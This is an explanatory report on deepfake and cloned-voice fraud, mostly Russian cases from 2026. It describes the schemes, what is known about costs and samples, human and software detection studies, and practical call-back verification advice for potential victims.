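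A digital mask covers the face of a real person in front of a camera. In each frame, the software locates that person's face, generates the target's face at the same angle and with the same expression, and blends it in. Some systems work from a single photograph, but pictures from several angles help. The fraudster can nod, laugh and react during a live call, while separate software converts the voice. The hands and body are still the fraudster's, and usually the hair too. The mask tends to slip or shimmer when the software loses track of the face, for instance when a hand passes in front of it or the head turns sharply to the side. A small, blurry call window hides many of these faults.

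Filippov considered the avatar the most dangerous kind because it works in real time. According to Zvezda's report of his speech, the victim sees an image generated for the situation and hears the caller's voice transformed into a familiar one. "Avatar" usually means a wholly generated figure, so the fraudster's own hair and build need not appear. Filippov also said that an avatar needs no additional preparation, but this can be true only of the call itself, since the system still needs a picture and a voice sample of the person being imitated.

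Software must also generate a live avatar faster than a recorded clip. At 25 frames a second, it has 40 milliseconds for each frame, and the lips must match a voice that is itself slightly delayed. The illusion is harder to maintain if the lips and voice fall out of step, or if the figure has to do something unusual, such as stand up and fetch an object. These limits depend on the software and the computer, and will probably matter less each year.

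Avatars and masks can both work live, so Filippov's emphasis on real time does not clearly separate them. The difference hardly matters to a victim. It is more useful to distinguish a recording, which can only be played, from a live fake, which can respond.

Live fakes that combine face and voice may still have been fairly unusual in mid-2026. In Bobyleva's report, Filippov described what a fraudster could do with an avatar, and the press centre's July warning about real-time fakes was in the future tense. A week later, RT's *Россиянам рассказали, как защитить биометрию от мошенников* (2026) cited the computer technology specialist Azamat Kanametov, who expected combined fakes to become a more real threat as the technology got cheaper. None of the three gave a count of such fakes.

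### Where the samples come from

Kanametov listed photographs, live streams, voice messages and the short round video clips that people send in messaging apps. One such clip can supply a fake with both a face that moves a little and several seconds of speech recorded close to the microphone. A fraudster can take material from a public page without contacting its owner. Private voice messages are harder to get, but a criminal who takes over a friend's account can download those too.

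A recorded phone call is usually worse material for copying a voice, because the phone line removes part of the sound and the speaker may be in a noisy street. Cleaning up the recording has mixed results. *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* found that it made the copy sound clearer but less like the speaker, while *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* found that it helped somewhat with noisy amateur recordings.

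The sample doesn't have to be in the same language as the fake. In the latter paper, changing the language lowered the similarity score by only about 0.05 on average. A Russian manager's conference talk in English could be used to fake a message in Russian, although Saygili and colleagues' system was weaker at Turkish speech when the sample was in English.

Kanametov advised people not to keep talking to suspicious callers and to avoid messenger bots and augmented-reality services from unknown developers. Slightly distorting photographs before posting them does not reliably protect them, because current algorithms can handle small changes of shape. Removing old videos may make someone a less convenient target. But a few seconds of speech are enough to make a recognisable copy, so a governor cannot keep recordings of their voice from fraudsters, and hardly anyone with an ordinary online life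 can either.

### Services and prices

Filippov also told the June forum that more than 150,000 online services could generate deepfakes, a number he attributed to unnamed experts. RT's *В МВД заявили о существовании более 150 тысяч сервисов, генерирующих дипфейки* (2026) opens by claiming that this many services specialise in deepfakes, but the quotation below refers only to services that "can" generate them. That much broader category includes general video editors and harmless apps that put a user's face into a film scene. Hundreds of websites and bots may also resell access to the same model.

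The figure of 150,000 services has no definition or counting method behind it, so it shows at most that such tools are easy to find and doesn't measure how many criminals use them. The ministry's own figure of 4,000 victims in five months would mean about 37 services per victim.

The price claims are more specific but not much better supported. *Дипфейки для обмана пользователей мошенниками стали массовыми* (CNews, 11 November 2026) put the cost at $5 to buy a deepfake and 50 roubles to rent one. The 50 roubles is a rental price, not the cost of making a fake, and an hour of access would be a very different purchase from a finished video. CNews also reported a fall in cost, relying on Izvestia, which had cited Marina Pavlova, founder of the legal aid agency Yunona, and Grigory Osipov, an independent investigator of cryptocurrency cases. Both said the cost had fallen about a hundredfold, over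 the past two years according to Pavlova.

Osipov says a good-quality fake used to cost more than $500, while a single fake now costs $5 or less. If the two differ in quality, that difference explains part of the price drop. Tseiko's figure of about $5 for a minute of video, down from several hundred dollars, is easier to interpret because it specifies a length.

The price of cloning a voice can't have fallen a hundredfold in two years, because it was already low in January 2024. Barrington and colleagues describe the automated calls that month in which a fake Joe Biden told voters to stay away from the New Hampshire primary. The man who made the audio used a cloning service that cost as little as $5 a month, and he received $150, mostly for his time and skill. A fraudster who can operate the software avoids paying someone else to make the audio, but a live call still takes a person to learn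 about the victim's family and keep up the conversation.

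## Recognising the schemes that use a copied voice or face

In most of the schemes that Russian police and prosecutors have described, the copied voice or face appears early and briefly. The ministry's press service told RIA Novosti in September that generated video messages from people close to the victim help fraudsters make contact, the first stage of an attack. After that, a second person who doesn't have to imitate anyone the victim knows often takes over and gets the money.

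In *When Your Clone Calls*, the Czech data journalist Šlerka (2026) describes a clear example from the United States. In July 2025 Sharon Brightwell's phone displayed her daughter's number, and she heard what sounded like her daughter stammering that she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. A man then took the phone, said he was the daughter's lawyer and asked for $15,000 in bail. Brightwell withdrew the cash and gave it in a box to the lawyer's supposed assistant.

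The fraudsters needed the cloned voice for only a few frightened sentences, which they could have prepared in advance. Kamil Malinka of Brno University of Technology told Šlerka that attackers almost exclusively use prepared recordings because the quality is better than with live voice conversion. Even if live conversion became perfect, fraudsters would probably keep the "lawyer" in the script, because he can name a sum and arrange a courier, which would sound odd from a sobbing daughter.

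### A friend or relative asks for money

This scheme begins with the theft of a messenger account. A woman in Zeya, a town in the Amur region of Russia's Far East, lost hers on 10 August 2026, according to police cited by the regional newspaper Amurskaya Pravda. She received a message, apparently from her sister, with a request to "vote" and a phishing link, which leads to a page built to steal logins. The fraudsters got into her chats and cloned her voice. They then sent her relatives and friends text messages requesting an urgent loan of 10,000 roubles, along with voice messages in which she appeared to ask for the money herself, and people recognised her voice and paid.

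She found out several days later, when friends called to ask whether someone had hacked her page. As of 20 August, the police were still deciding whether to open a criminal case. They did not give the total loss or the number of victims.

The stolen account gave the fraudsters almost everything they needed: a trusted name, a list of people to ask and perhaps the voice samples.

The same fraud also works through text messages alone. Vesti reported that in August the St Petersburg cyber police described a version in which the fraudster writes from the friend's real account and continues the existing conversation. After a few messages, the fraudster asks the victim to lend money, pay a fine or vote for something. The vote may be more useful to the fraudsters than the loan, because it can give them another account to write from. The "sister" in Zeya may have been an earlier victim.

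### A manager or official announces a call from the security services

In this scheme, the person with the familiar voice may not ask for money, but only say that someone from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, will be in touch. The FSB's office in Penza, a city south-east of Moscow, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that fraudsters fake the voice or image of a manager or colleague and mention an unscheduled inspection, a data leak or a request from the authorities. A fake FSB "curator" then demands complete obedience and makes the employee take out loans and move the money to "safe accounts", supposedly to save the company's funds.

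The deputy director of a gold-mining company in the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia lost 12 million roubles this way in the summer of 2026. In July a man he took for his boss rang to say that "people from the FSB" wanted to speak to him. A supposed FSB officer then rang and said that someone had tried to send a million roubles in the deputy director's name to a person financing the Ukrainian army, so he might face charges of assisting terrorism. The callers told him to keep silent, buy a new phone, install certain apps and stay reachable day and night.

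The pressure lasted almost a month. He gave couriers 2.4 million roubles in cash, then 4.4 million, then 5.2 million that he had borrowed from acquaintances. Each courier identified himself with the password "Fleet". When the callers demanded another 4.5 million, he remembered talks the police had given about such schemes and reported the fraud. Investigators opened a criminal case.

Rossiyskaya Gazeta called this a deepfake in its headline, but its article mentions only a call from someone posing as the boss, and the prosecutors it quotes don't mention AI. The case shows well how the script works, but it is poor evidence that anyone cloned a voice.

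The evidence is better for schemes that impersonate a public official. The ministry described how they work in July 2025, according to a www1.ru report citing TASS. Fraudsters create a WhatsApp or Telegram account in the name of a governor or mayor, write to people from it and sometimes make a deepfaked video call, blaming a poor connection for any faults in the picture. The "official" then tells the target to expect an important conversation with law enforcement, and the next caller pressures them.

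Lenta.ru's *Московского пенсионера обманули на 20 миллионов рублей звонком с «главой госоргана»* (2026), drawing on the city prosecutor's office, describes how fraudsters deceived a 75-year-old man in Moscow. He first received a notice that a video call was coming. On the call, the fraudsters used a deepfake of the head of a state body to tell him that some of his money had financed crime, and persuaded him to "cooperate". For a month he withdrew cash, counted it in front of his computer screen and gave it to couriers. He also sold his car. The fraudsters sent him "documents" through a messaging app confirming receipt of the money. He lost more than 20.6 million roubles, and in late July the prosecutors were still trying to identify the people involved.

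A pensioner in Ust-Ilimsk, a town in the Irkutsk region, gave 26 million roubles to fraudsters posing as the region's governor, Igor Kobzev. Kobzev said they had copied his voice and appearance. The fraudsters worked on her for more than a month, and the police had to bring in doctors and rescue workers to convince her that she had been deceived, Vesti reported on 3 November.

In a third case, from Penza, the scammers used a video message instead of a live call. Bank staff grew suspicious when an elderly relative of a local politician tried to transfer a large sum, and they contacted her son, who couldn't quickly talk her out of it either. She had received a video from an unknown number in which a colonel from one of the security agencies urged her to transfer the money and tell nobody. Specialists found that the video was AI-generated, making this one of the few Russian cases where somebody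 examined the fake itself. Rossiyskaya Gazeta published the story on 7 October 2026 but did not report when it happened or whether the transfer went through.

### From Arup to a Siberian gold company

In the best-known corporate case, a finance officer at the Hong Kong branch of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video conference in January 2024 with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues from London. According to Šlerka, all of them were deepfakes that the attackers had made from publicly available videos. The officer made 15 transfers totalling $25.6 million.

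Fraudsters were already impersonating chief executives in 2019, when someone posing as the head of a German parent company telephoned a British energy firm and obtained €220,000. At Arup the attackers also put fake colleagues in the meeting, and each one who raised no objection seemed to confirm that the order was genuine.

The Krasnoyarsk case of 2026 also relied on a superior's authority, but the gold company's deputy director lost personal rather than company money. He emptied his savings and borrowed from people he knew, losing the equivalent of roughly $140,000. A rule that a second person must approve every large payment might have stopped the Arup transfers, which an employee made from company funds, but it would not have helped in Krasnoyarsk, where no company payment took place. Firms that protect only their accounts department therefore leave the rest of their staff exposed.

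Šlerka mentions a failed attempt to defraud the online retailer GymBeam in the Czech Republic, but doesn't give the sum involved or say why it failed.

### A teacher's voice

Several public warnings about this scheme appeared in the autumn of 2026, but none includes a named victim, a sum or a school. Moscow's education department issued one at the start of the school year, as the television channel Five reported on 3 September. The Interior Ministry issued another on 22 October.

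Recordings of teachers from lessons, webinars and parents' meetings end up online, as the Krasnoyarsk news site Newslab explained. The fraudster clones the voice, calls a parent, posing as the class teacher, and asks for an urgent payment towards some contribution or for a code from a text message. Sometimes the caller says instead that something has happened to the child. In the ministry's version, which Rossiyskaya Gazeta took from RIA Novosti, the caller cites an unspecified "urgent problem" in a voice that may be practically identical to the real teacher's.

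The code can be worth more to fraudsters than the contribution. Banks and other online services send such codes to confirm a login or a payment, so a parent who reads one out may give them access to an account without agreeing to transfer money.

Fraudsters can also target pupils. Pyotr Shcherbachenko of Russia's Financial University described fraudsters who take over a teacher's messenger account, or create a copy with the teacher's name and photograph, and then send an alarming voice message to a child or a whole class group. They demand an immediate reply and sometimes threaten administrative trouble, Vesti reported. Messaging a class group would reach every family at once, but it is risky for the fraudster because one parent who rings the teacher can warn the others. The ministry's materials similarly suggest that parents ask whether the caller has made the same request to other families.

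The scheme is not technically difficult, and the warnings may well be based on real complaints. Newslab says the scheme is gaining popularity but gives no count of cases.

### A celebrity in an advertisement or appeal

Unlike in the other schemes, the victim of a deepfaked advertisement makes the first contact. In the version the ministry described to online shoppers in October, a fake shop offers electronics and other goods at a large discount, which it attributes to delivery from abroad or a big sale. A generated video of a well-known person makes the offer more convincing. The customer pays in full and waits up to a month. On the delivery day, the shop says the order is stuck in customs, and it never returns the money. The shop rushes buyers with phrases such as "only today" or "two items left", RIA Novosti reported.

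On 23 November the ministry's cybercrime department warned about fake accounts impersonating famous people and heads of state bodies. Fraudsters copy names and photographs from real profiles and use the fake ones to offer fictitious investments, ask for money or collect personal data, according to the parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The department mentioned deepfakes only as something criminals may add to be more convincing.

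Fundraising appeals follow the same pattern but exploit a different emotion. On 21 February 2026, two days before Defender of the Fatherland Day, Russian outlets reported that fraudsters were using fake videos and voice recordings of celebrities and military figures to collect donations. The entry in the OECD's monitor includes no details of victims or sums of money, and neither do newspaper accounts of the ministry's October and November warnings.

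The closest case with a reported loss involved no confirmed deepfake. A woman in Kuznetsk, in the Penza region, exchanged messages in Russian with someone who claimed to be a famous Korean singer. After a couple of weeks, a "transport company" sent her a photograph of a safe and said the singer had sent her a parcel from South Korea. She paid 82,000 roubles to receive it, realised a day later that it was fraud and went to the police. Rossiyskaya Gazeta included the story in an article about deepfakes but described only messages.

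Fraudsters on dating sites can generate photographs and video of a person who has never existed, so they often don't need to copy a real one. In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a group of 27 people who had used deepfakes on dating platforms to take $46 million from victims across Asia.

Some fakes in mass advertising are crude, and Malinka speculated to Šlerka that this may sometimes be deliberate. A poor fake would draw responses mainly from people who are easy to deceive, so the fraudster would waste less time on sceptics.

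### What the requests have in common

Warnings about this kind of fraud usually list the same signs: impersonation of someone in authority, urgency, secrecy, a move to another channel, and a request for money, codes or personal data. The Russian cases match this list to varying degrees.

| Case in 2026 | Borrowed authority | Pressure | Order to keep quiet | New channel or speaker | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
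| Zeya | Friend or relative | "Urgent" loan | Not reported | None | 10,000 roubles from each contact |
| Penza | Colonel | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Large bank transfer |
| Krasnoyarsk region | Boss, then FSB officer | Threat of a terrorism case | Yes | Second caller, new phone and apps | 12 million roubles in cash |
| Moscow | Head of a state body | Claim that he had financed crime | Not reported | Video call, then messenger | 20.6 million roubles in cash |
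| Ust-Ilimsk | Governor | More than a month of persuasion | Not reported | Not reported | 26 million roubles |

Only the borrowed authority and the request appear in every row. Some of the gaps must be there because the news reports are brief, since it is hard to keep someone handing over cash for a month if they discuss it with their family. In Zeya, though, the fraudsters didn't need to change channel because they already controlled the one their victims trusted. A request can still be fraudulent if it stays in the usual chat and doesn't mention secrecy.

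Urgency is also harder to spot in the large cases. The Moscow pensioner had a month to think, and he received paperwork for his money. Someone who expects a fraudster to shout and rush them might find such a slow, orderly procedure reassuring. The pressure in these cases comes from constant contact, which leaves the victim little time to consider the story alone. A new phone probably helps the fraudsters by separating their calls from the victim's ordinary life and contacts.

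The demands can go beyond money and data. The FSB in Penza said that criminals may later offer to help a victim recover the stolen funds, for a reward, and then demand information about large enterprises or the sabotage of military, transport or banking facilities. It gave no specific example of this.

### Large sums or small ones

The schemes that impersonate officials fit the view of Sberbank's Kuznetsov that criminals reserve deepfakes mainly for targeted attacks on large sums. Šlerka similarly argues that impersonating executives takes so much preparation that only a large sum makes it worthwhile.

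The Zeya case doesn't fit this pattern, because the fraudsters used one cloned voice on a whole list of contacts. At the $5 per fake that CNews reported, a single transfer of 10,000 roubles would pay for more than twenty fakes. The teacher's "contribution" and the discounted electronics would also bring in small amounts from many people. These schemes need much less work per victim than a month of daily calls to a pensioner.

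TASS's *Deepfakes become fraudsters’ key trend in 2025* (2025) quotes Dmitry Sarantsev, a security executive at VTB, another large bank, who singled out fake messages in the voices of relatives or bank employees. VTB also estimated that the average amount in attempted thefts had fallen fourfold that year. That average covers every kind of fraud attack, so it can't show what deepfake cases cost and doesn't necessarily contradict Kuznetsov's account.

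Kuznetsov may be right about the money but wrong about the number of cases. Suppose each victim of a large attack lost 16 million roubles, roughly his average, and every other victim lost 10,000. About 123 large losses would then bring the total for the ministry's 4,000 victims to 2 billion roubles, so 3% of the victims would account for 98% of the money. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but most victims could still have lost only the price of a cheap phone. News reports probably make the large cases look more typical than they are, because prosecutors are more likely to publicise a loss of 20 million roubles than one of 10,000.

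### What a fake adds to a plain text or call

A copied voice is useful to a fraudster only if the victim can recognise it. Few customers know what any particular bank employee sounds like, so cloning an employee's voice, as in VTB's example, has very little advantage over using an ordinary confident caller. The colonel in the Penza video may not have been a copy of a real person, and the fraudsters used AI there instead of an actor in uniform.

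When scammers pose as a friend or relative, a text from a stolen account is often enough, as the St Petersburg police described. But a cautious friend might want to hear the person before sending money, and a cloned voice message gets past that precaution. In the old "relative in trouble" call, someone posing as a police officer or friend reported the accident. Šlerka writes that the scam succeeds significantly more often when the victim hears the grandchild's own voice, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta writes that the old panicked phone call has practically stopped working. Both claims are plausible, but neither source gives figures.

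A copied voice lets a fraudster posing as a manager phone instead of having to write. The Arup case is probably the strongest example of a fraud that depended on the technology, because no text or ordinary call could have shown the finance officer a meeting full of familiar colleagues.

When fraudsters pose as officials, it is harder to judge how much a copied face helps them. People know a governor's face from television, and seeing it on a live call must be persuasive. But in July 2026 a 16-year-old in the Penza region gave a stranger 12 million roubles of his parents' money after callers posing as state employees told him he was under suspicion of extremism. Rossiyskaya Gazeta mentions no copied voice or face in that case, though the sum was the same as in Krasnoyarsk and the threat was similar. In Ust-Ilimsk the fraudsters had both a governor's face and more than a month to work on one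 woman, and nobody can now tell how much each contributed.

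## Checking who is really calling

Someone who hears a familiar voice asking for money does not have to work out whether it is a copy. They can hang up and ring the real person. The ministry gave the same advice in July, as Shevchenko reported, and again in November. In order, the steps are:

1. End the call, or stop answering the messages. "I'll ring you back" is explanation enough.
2. Do nothing the caller asked for. That includes small things such as opening a link, installing an app or promising to keep quiet.
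3. Reach the person through an independent channel. For a relative or colleague, this usually means an ordinary phone call to a number that was in the contacts before the suspicious message came. For a bank or a state body, it means the number on its official website.
4. Describe the request to whoever answers and settle it there, without going back to the first call.

The check works because a fraudster controls only the channel they used to make contact. When an accountant dials her director's number, the phone network connects her to his phone, no matter whose face appears on the other call. To deceive her, the fraudster would have to control that phone too. This is true however convincing the fake is, so the check will still work as fakes improve.

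Valentina Shilina, who heads the "Call Back Yourself" project at Moscow's information technology department, advises people to hang up and ring a known number "at any doubt", according to the Moskva news agency's *Эксперты проекта «Перезвони сам» дали рекомендации по защите от дипфейков*. But she also says that a good fake may be no different from an ordinary call, so it might raise no doubt. The ministry's November wording, as RIA Novosti reported it, is more useful because it makes an unusual request for money, codes or confidential information reason enough to ring back, even if the caller seems completely genuine.

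### How the check can fail

Sometimes the second channel is not separate from the first. In Zeya, the fraudsters controlled the woman's messenger account. A friend who replied with an ordinary call to her mobile would have reached her, but a messenger call might have reached the fraudsters again.

A fraudster can also plant the number that a victim will later use to call back. Life.ru's *Первые 5 минут самые важные* (2026) describes messages that begin "Mum, this is my new number". Once the mother saves that number under her son's name, her phone will show his name when the fraudster rings, and she will reach the fraudster when she calls back. She should ring the old number before she saves the new one. If the old number no longer works, she needs to confirm the change with another relative or one of her son's friends.

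Criminals can falsify the number displayed on an incoming call. Sharon Brightwell's phone displayed her daughter's number. Falsifying the displayed number doesn't redirect outgoing calls, so if Brightwell had hung up and dialled that number, her daughter's phone should have rung. Calling back is less reliable if a criminal has taken over the number itself, for instance by persuading the mobile operator to issue a new SIM card. In that case, it helps to call someone who is probably with the supposed caller. On some landlines, the connection can stay open for a while after only one side hangs up, so it is safer to ring back from a different phone.

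The real person may not answer. *Not in Their Own Voice*, published by www1.ru, reported that in August 2024 the Bank of Russia advised people who could not call to message the acquaintance a personal question that only they could answer. Asking a second contact or waiting is usually safer. An unanswered call does not confirm the request, and fraudsters can pick a time when the person is on a plane. Waiting could do harm if the emergency is real, but sending money an hour later very rarely makes an accident worse, and hospitals and police stations have public numbers people can call to check.

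In the largest cases, the victims seem never to have started the check, and in Krasnoyarsk the callers had ordered silence. A caller's order not to hang up or not to tell anyone is a good reason to hang up and tell someone.

By contrast, Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and proposed that people draw a suspicious speaker into a longer conversation by asking open-ended questions. The evidence for this is weak. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 76.7% for unscripted speech and 56.7% for scripted speech, but neither length nor scripting had a statistically significant effect when the researchers put both into one model. The listeners also heard only recordings, whereas a longer conversation on a live call gives the fraudster more time to persuade the victim.

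Finally, the person who answers may be genuine and still be repeating a fraudster's story. The Krasnoyarsk victim borrowed some of the money from acquaintances. If they had rung him back, they would have reached the right man, and he would probably have confirmed that he needed the money. So it is worth asking what the money is for and whether anyone has told the borrower to keep it secret.

### Code words, questions and gestures

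Officials also recommend several checks that people can make during the call itself, and companies can require a second approver.

| Check | Cost | How a fraudster can beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | A few minutes | Take over the number, or deceive the real person first |
| Family code word | Agreeing on it beforehand and remembering it in a panic | Find it in a stolen chat, or pass the phone to a "lawyer" who wouldn't know it |
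| Personal question | No preparation, but the real person may forget the answer | Look up the answer on social media or in old messages |
| Turning the head or moving a hand on video | A few seconds of awkwardness | Use software that copes with the movement, or blame the connection |
| Second approver in a company | Staff time and a delay on every large payment | Impersonate the approver too, or go after the employee's own savings |

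Anton Rastashchenov, who heads a section of the ministry's cybercrime department, recommended the code word in September 2026. Vek reported that he considers it the most reliable protection, but on this point quoted him only as saying that "life is such now" that it is better to have one. Zvezda described the code as an additional check that can be a word, a sign or an agreed action.

The city institution Moscow Security gives the most practical version of the code-word advice, in *«Московская безопасность» разработала схему защиты от дипфейков*. It advises families never to discuss the word in chats and to replace it if it leaks. Someone who gets a request for money should ask for the word, then end the conversation whatever the answer and ring back on a known number. Ringing back matters because a fraudster may have learned the word, or a frightened teenager may have forgotten it. None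 of these recommendations comes with a test of how often people remember the word or think to ask for it. The word is probably most useful when ringing back is impossible.

A personal question needs no preparation, but a fraudster may know the answer. Shilina's project warns that fraudsters collect details of a victim's life before they call. In a hijacked chat, they can also search years of messages for details such as a pet's name. A question about something the two people have only discussed face to face is harder for a fraudster to answer.

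Rastashchenov also suggested asking a video caller to turn their head sharply or pass a hand in front of their face, which he was "sure" would still make some neural networks glitch. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested both movements on live fakes. Six volunteers recorded 108 video sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with one of 24 other people's faces, swapped in using two free programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. Detection software scored each picture for signs of forgery. The table gives the chance that it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine picture, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

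| What the person did | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Did two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Head turns look helpful, but with only six people the gain could be chance. FaceFusion's fakes were harder to detect when people covered their faces than when they sat still. This may be because Firc and colleagues had switched on an option that leaves hands and other objects in front of the face untouched, but they did not run the program without it. Several random movements together worked much better than any single one. The average over a whole session scored 0.988, compared with 0.878 for holding still.

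All of these scores come from software that examined every frame, and a worried parent looking at a small phone screen will see less. The fakes also took slightly longer to complete each movement, typically 3.6 or 4.0 seconds compared with 3.1 for a real face, but hardly anyone could notice that on an ordinary call. A face that tears or slips is a good reason to hang up, but a clean turn of the head is only weak evidence that the caller is real.

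*PITCH* (2024) proposed an audio counterpart for company call centres, in which a representative asks a suspicious caller to perform a task with their voice. The task is meant to expose software that converts a voice in real time.

A second approver protects company money only if they check the request separately. At Arup, an approver who joined the video conference would have seen the same fake colleagues as the finance officer. If an approver signs because the accountant says the director rang, both are relying on the same phone call.

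### The ministry's signs and what people notice

In April 2025 the ministry's cybercrime department listed signs of a deepfake, according to www1.ru's *Robotic voice and strange requests*, which cites TASS. The signs were a "robotic" voice or unnatural intonation, rare blinking, lips out of sync with the sound, unusual movements, and odd requests through unusual channels. The department advised people who heard a robotic voice to contact the supposed caller separately. Since this check depends on noticing a flaw, a good copy would never prompt it.

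The signs Rastashchenov gave in September 2026 were partly the reverse of the earlier ones. He mentioned skin that looks too perfect, strange light, an unusually quiet background, wrong word stress and phrases the person would not normally use.

Four recent experiments measured how well people tell fakes from real recordings. Besides testing whether people could tell if two voices belonged to one person, Barrington and colleagues asked 300 other listeners to judge single clips as real or AI-generated. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the opening lines of scam calls, read by either two human speakers or two stock AI voices. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) showed each participant four short videos of public figures. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used 40 videos from each of two research collections.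 Guessing would give 50% in all four.

| Experiment | Material | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Single voice clips, half of them clones | 300 | about 64% |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 16 scam-call clips, half of them AI | 22 | 37.5% |
| Chen and Goh | Videos with sound | 195 | 76% |
| Hashmi and colleagues | Videos with sound, first collection | 110 | 63.3% |
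| Hashmi and colleagues | Videos with sound, second collection | 110 | 59.5% |

The 37.5% is odd, because people who cannot hear any difference should be right about half the time by guessing. The human speakers were reading scripts with "uh" and "um" written in, which may have made them sound fake. With only 22 listeners and 16 clips, the safest conclusion is that people could not tell the difference.

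Earlier studies of voices alone gave somewhat better results. Barrington and colleagues cite accuracies of 70%, 73% and 80% from work published between 2022 and 2024, none of which used the best commercial cloning of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 listening studies, many of which report accuracies between 60% and 80%. The decline in accuracy is consistent with better cloning, but the tasks differ too much to prove it.

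An accuracy of 64% is very little help to someone deciding whether to pay. Barrington and colleagues' listeners recognised 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. If 10 out of 1,000 voice messages asking for money were clones, listeners this accurate would catch about six of them and wrongly suspect about 320 genuine messages. Fewer than 2% of the messages they suspected would be fakes.

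The individual signs are not much more useful. Robotic speech once gave many fakes away, but *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that newer systems sound closer to real speech and that listening alone is not reliable. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues played 40 real voices and 40 clones to 50 listeners in Britain and found that clones can sound as real as human recordings. They removed breaths and background noise from both sets, which took away some clues, but they made the clones in 2024 or earlier, so a fraudster today probably has better tools.

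Background noise is also a poor guide to whether a voice is real. In Barrington and colleagues' main experiment, it had no significant effect on how accurately people classified the recordings overall, and the researchers recommend ignoring it, even though the six recordings that everyone classified correctly were all real and contained audible noise, mouth clicks and hesitations. Listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study trusted pauses, filler words and emotion, but the AI clips had these too.

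Blinking and lip movement are harder to assess because the video experiments mostly recorded broader impressions. In Chen and Goh's study, people who relied on the look of the face correctly identified 84% of the deepfakes, compared with 72% for all participants. The difference may overstate how much looking at the face helps, since people who spot an obvious flaw will name it as their reason. People who relied on the technical quality of the video identified only 48%. On a real call, a bad connection can also put a genuine caller's lips out of sync with their voice.

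Knowing the person may help less than most people expect. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed viewers silent clips. Viewers accepted 26.68% of the fakes as real, but 31.94% when the face belonged to a well-known public figure. They identified human lookalikes 95.24% of the time. In one study that Gohsen and colleagues review, people recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. None of these experiments tested how well parents recognise fakes of their own children.

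People also overestimate how well they can spot deepfakes. In Hashmi and colleagues' study, participants rated their confidence about 12 percentage points above their accuracy. Chen and Goh's participants were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, although they got more of the deepfakes wrong.

Practice has improved people's ability to spot deepfakes modestly at best. Hashmi and colleagues told participants the right answer after every video and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose to only about 68%, and some of that gain must come from remembering the answers. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not improve their answers.

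Barrington and colleagues point out that participants in such tests know some of the material is fake and give it their full attention, so real victims may do worse. But distraction alone may not be the problem. When Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they listened to cloned newsreaders, the listeners' accuracy did not generally fall. Fear for a child is a different kind of mental load and much harder to reproduce in a laboratory.

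The most useful item on the ministry's 2025 list is an odd request through an unusual channel, because people can notice it even when the fake voice or video is convincing.

### From first ring to decision

Suppose an accountant, Irina, gets a video call in a messaging app at 16:40 on a Friday. The account has her director's name and photograph, and the face and voice match his. She knows he is on a business trip. The caller asks her to send 4.8 million roubles to a new supplier before the bank stops taking payments at 17:00, posts the supplier's bank details in the chat, and tells her not to discuss the payment because the deal is confidential.

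The picture is a little blurred, but so are the director's real calls from the road, so Irina doesn't try to judge whether the video is real. An urgent request to pay an unfamiliar account is reason enough to check. She says she will call back, and hangs up even though the caller objects that he is about to go into a meeting. She doesn't prepare the payment just in case, because a prepared payment is easier to send by mistake or under pressure.

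At 16:43 she finds the director's mobile number in the staff directory and dials it from the office phone. Nobody answers. This fits the caller's story about the meeting, but a fraudster could also have known when the director would be busy. She tries the colleague travelling with the director, who doesn't pick up either.

At 16:50 her own phone rings and shows the director's number. The familiar voice says, "It's me, go ahead." This is an incoming call, so the number on the screen may be false. It is the easiest point to go wrong, because it feels like the call back she was waiting for. She says she will ring straight back, hangs up and dials the director's number herself.

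If the director answers and knows nothing about a supplier, Irina refuses the payment, keeps the chat as evidence and warns her colleagues, because the fraudsters may try one of them next. (Had she already paid, her first call would be to the bank.)

If the director answers and confirms the request, she knows that it came from him but not that the payment is legitimate, because someone may have deceived him with a false invoice. The finance director, as second approver, calls the director separately and compares the account details with the contract.

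If nobody has reached him by 17:00, the payment waits until Monday. The delay may annoy a real supplier or cost the company a penalty. Irina will find that easier to accept if the director has already told her in person that he will never blame her for holding up a payment to check it.

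## Using software to detect a fake

A detector is a program that takes a recording or a live picture and returns a score for how likely it is that AI made or altered it. Irina might try one because it seems quicker than a series of phone calls. The best detectors do far better than the listeners who judged 64% of voice clips correctly, but mostly on material that resembles their training data, and a fraudster can use material that doesn't.

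### What the software measures

Designers of the simpler audio detectors choose which properties of the sound the program measures. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) compares several of these properties. Formants are the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish one vowel from another. Cepstral coefficients summarise how a sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. Prosody is the rhythm and melody of speech. A cloned voice can differ from a real one in all of these by amounts too small to hear.

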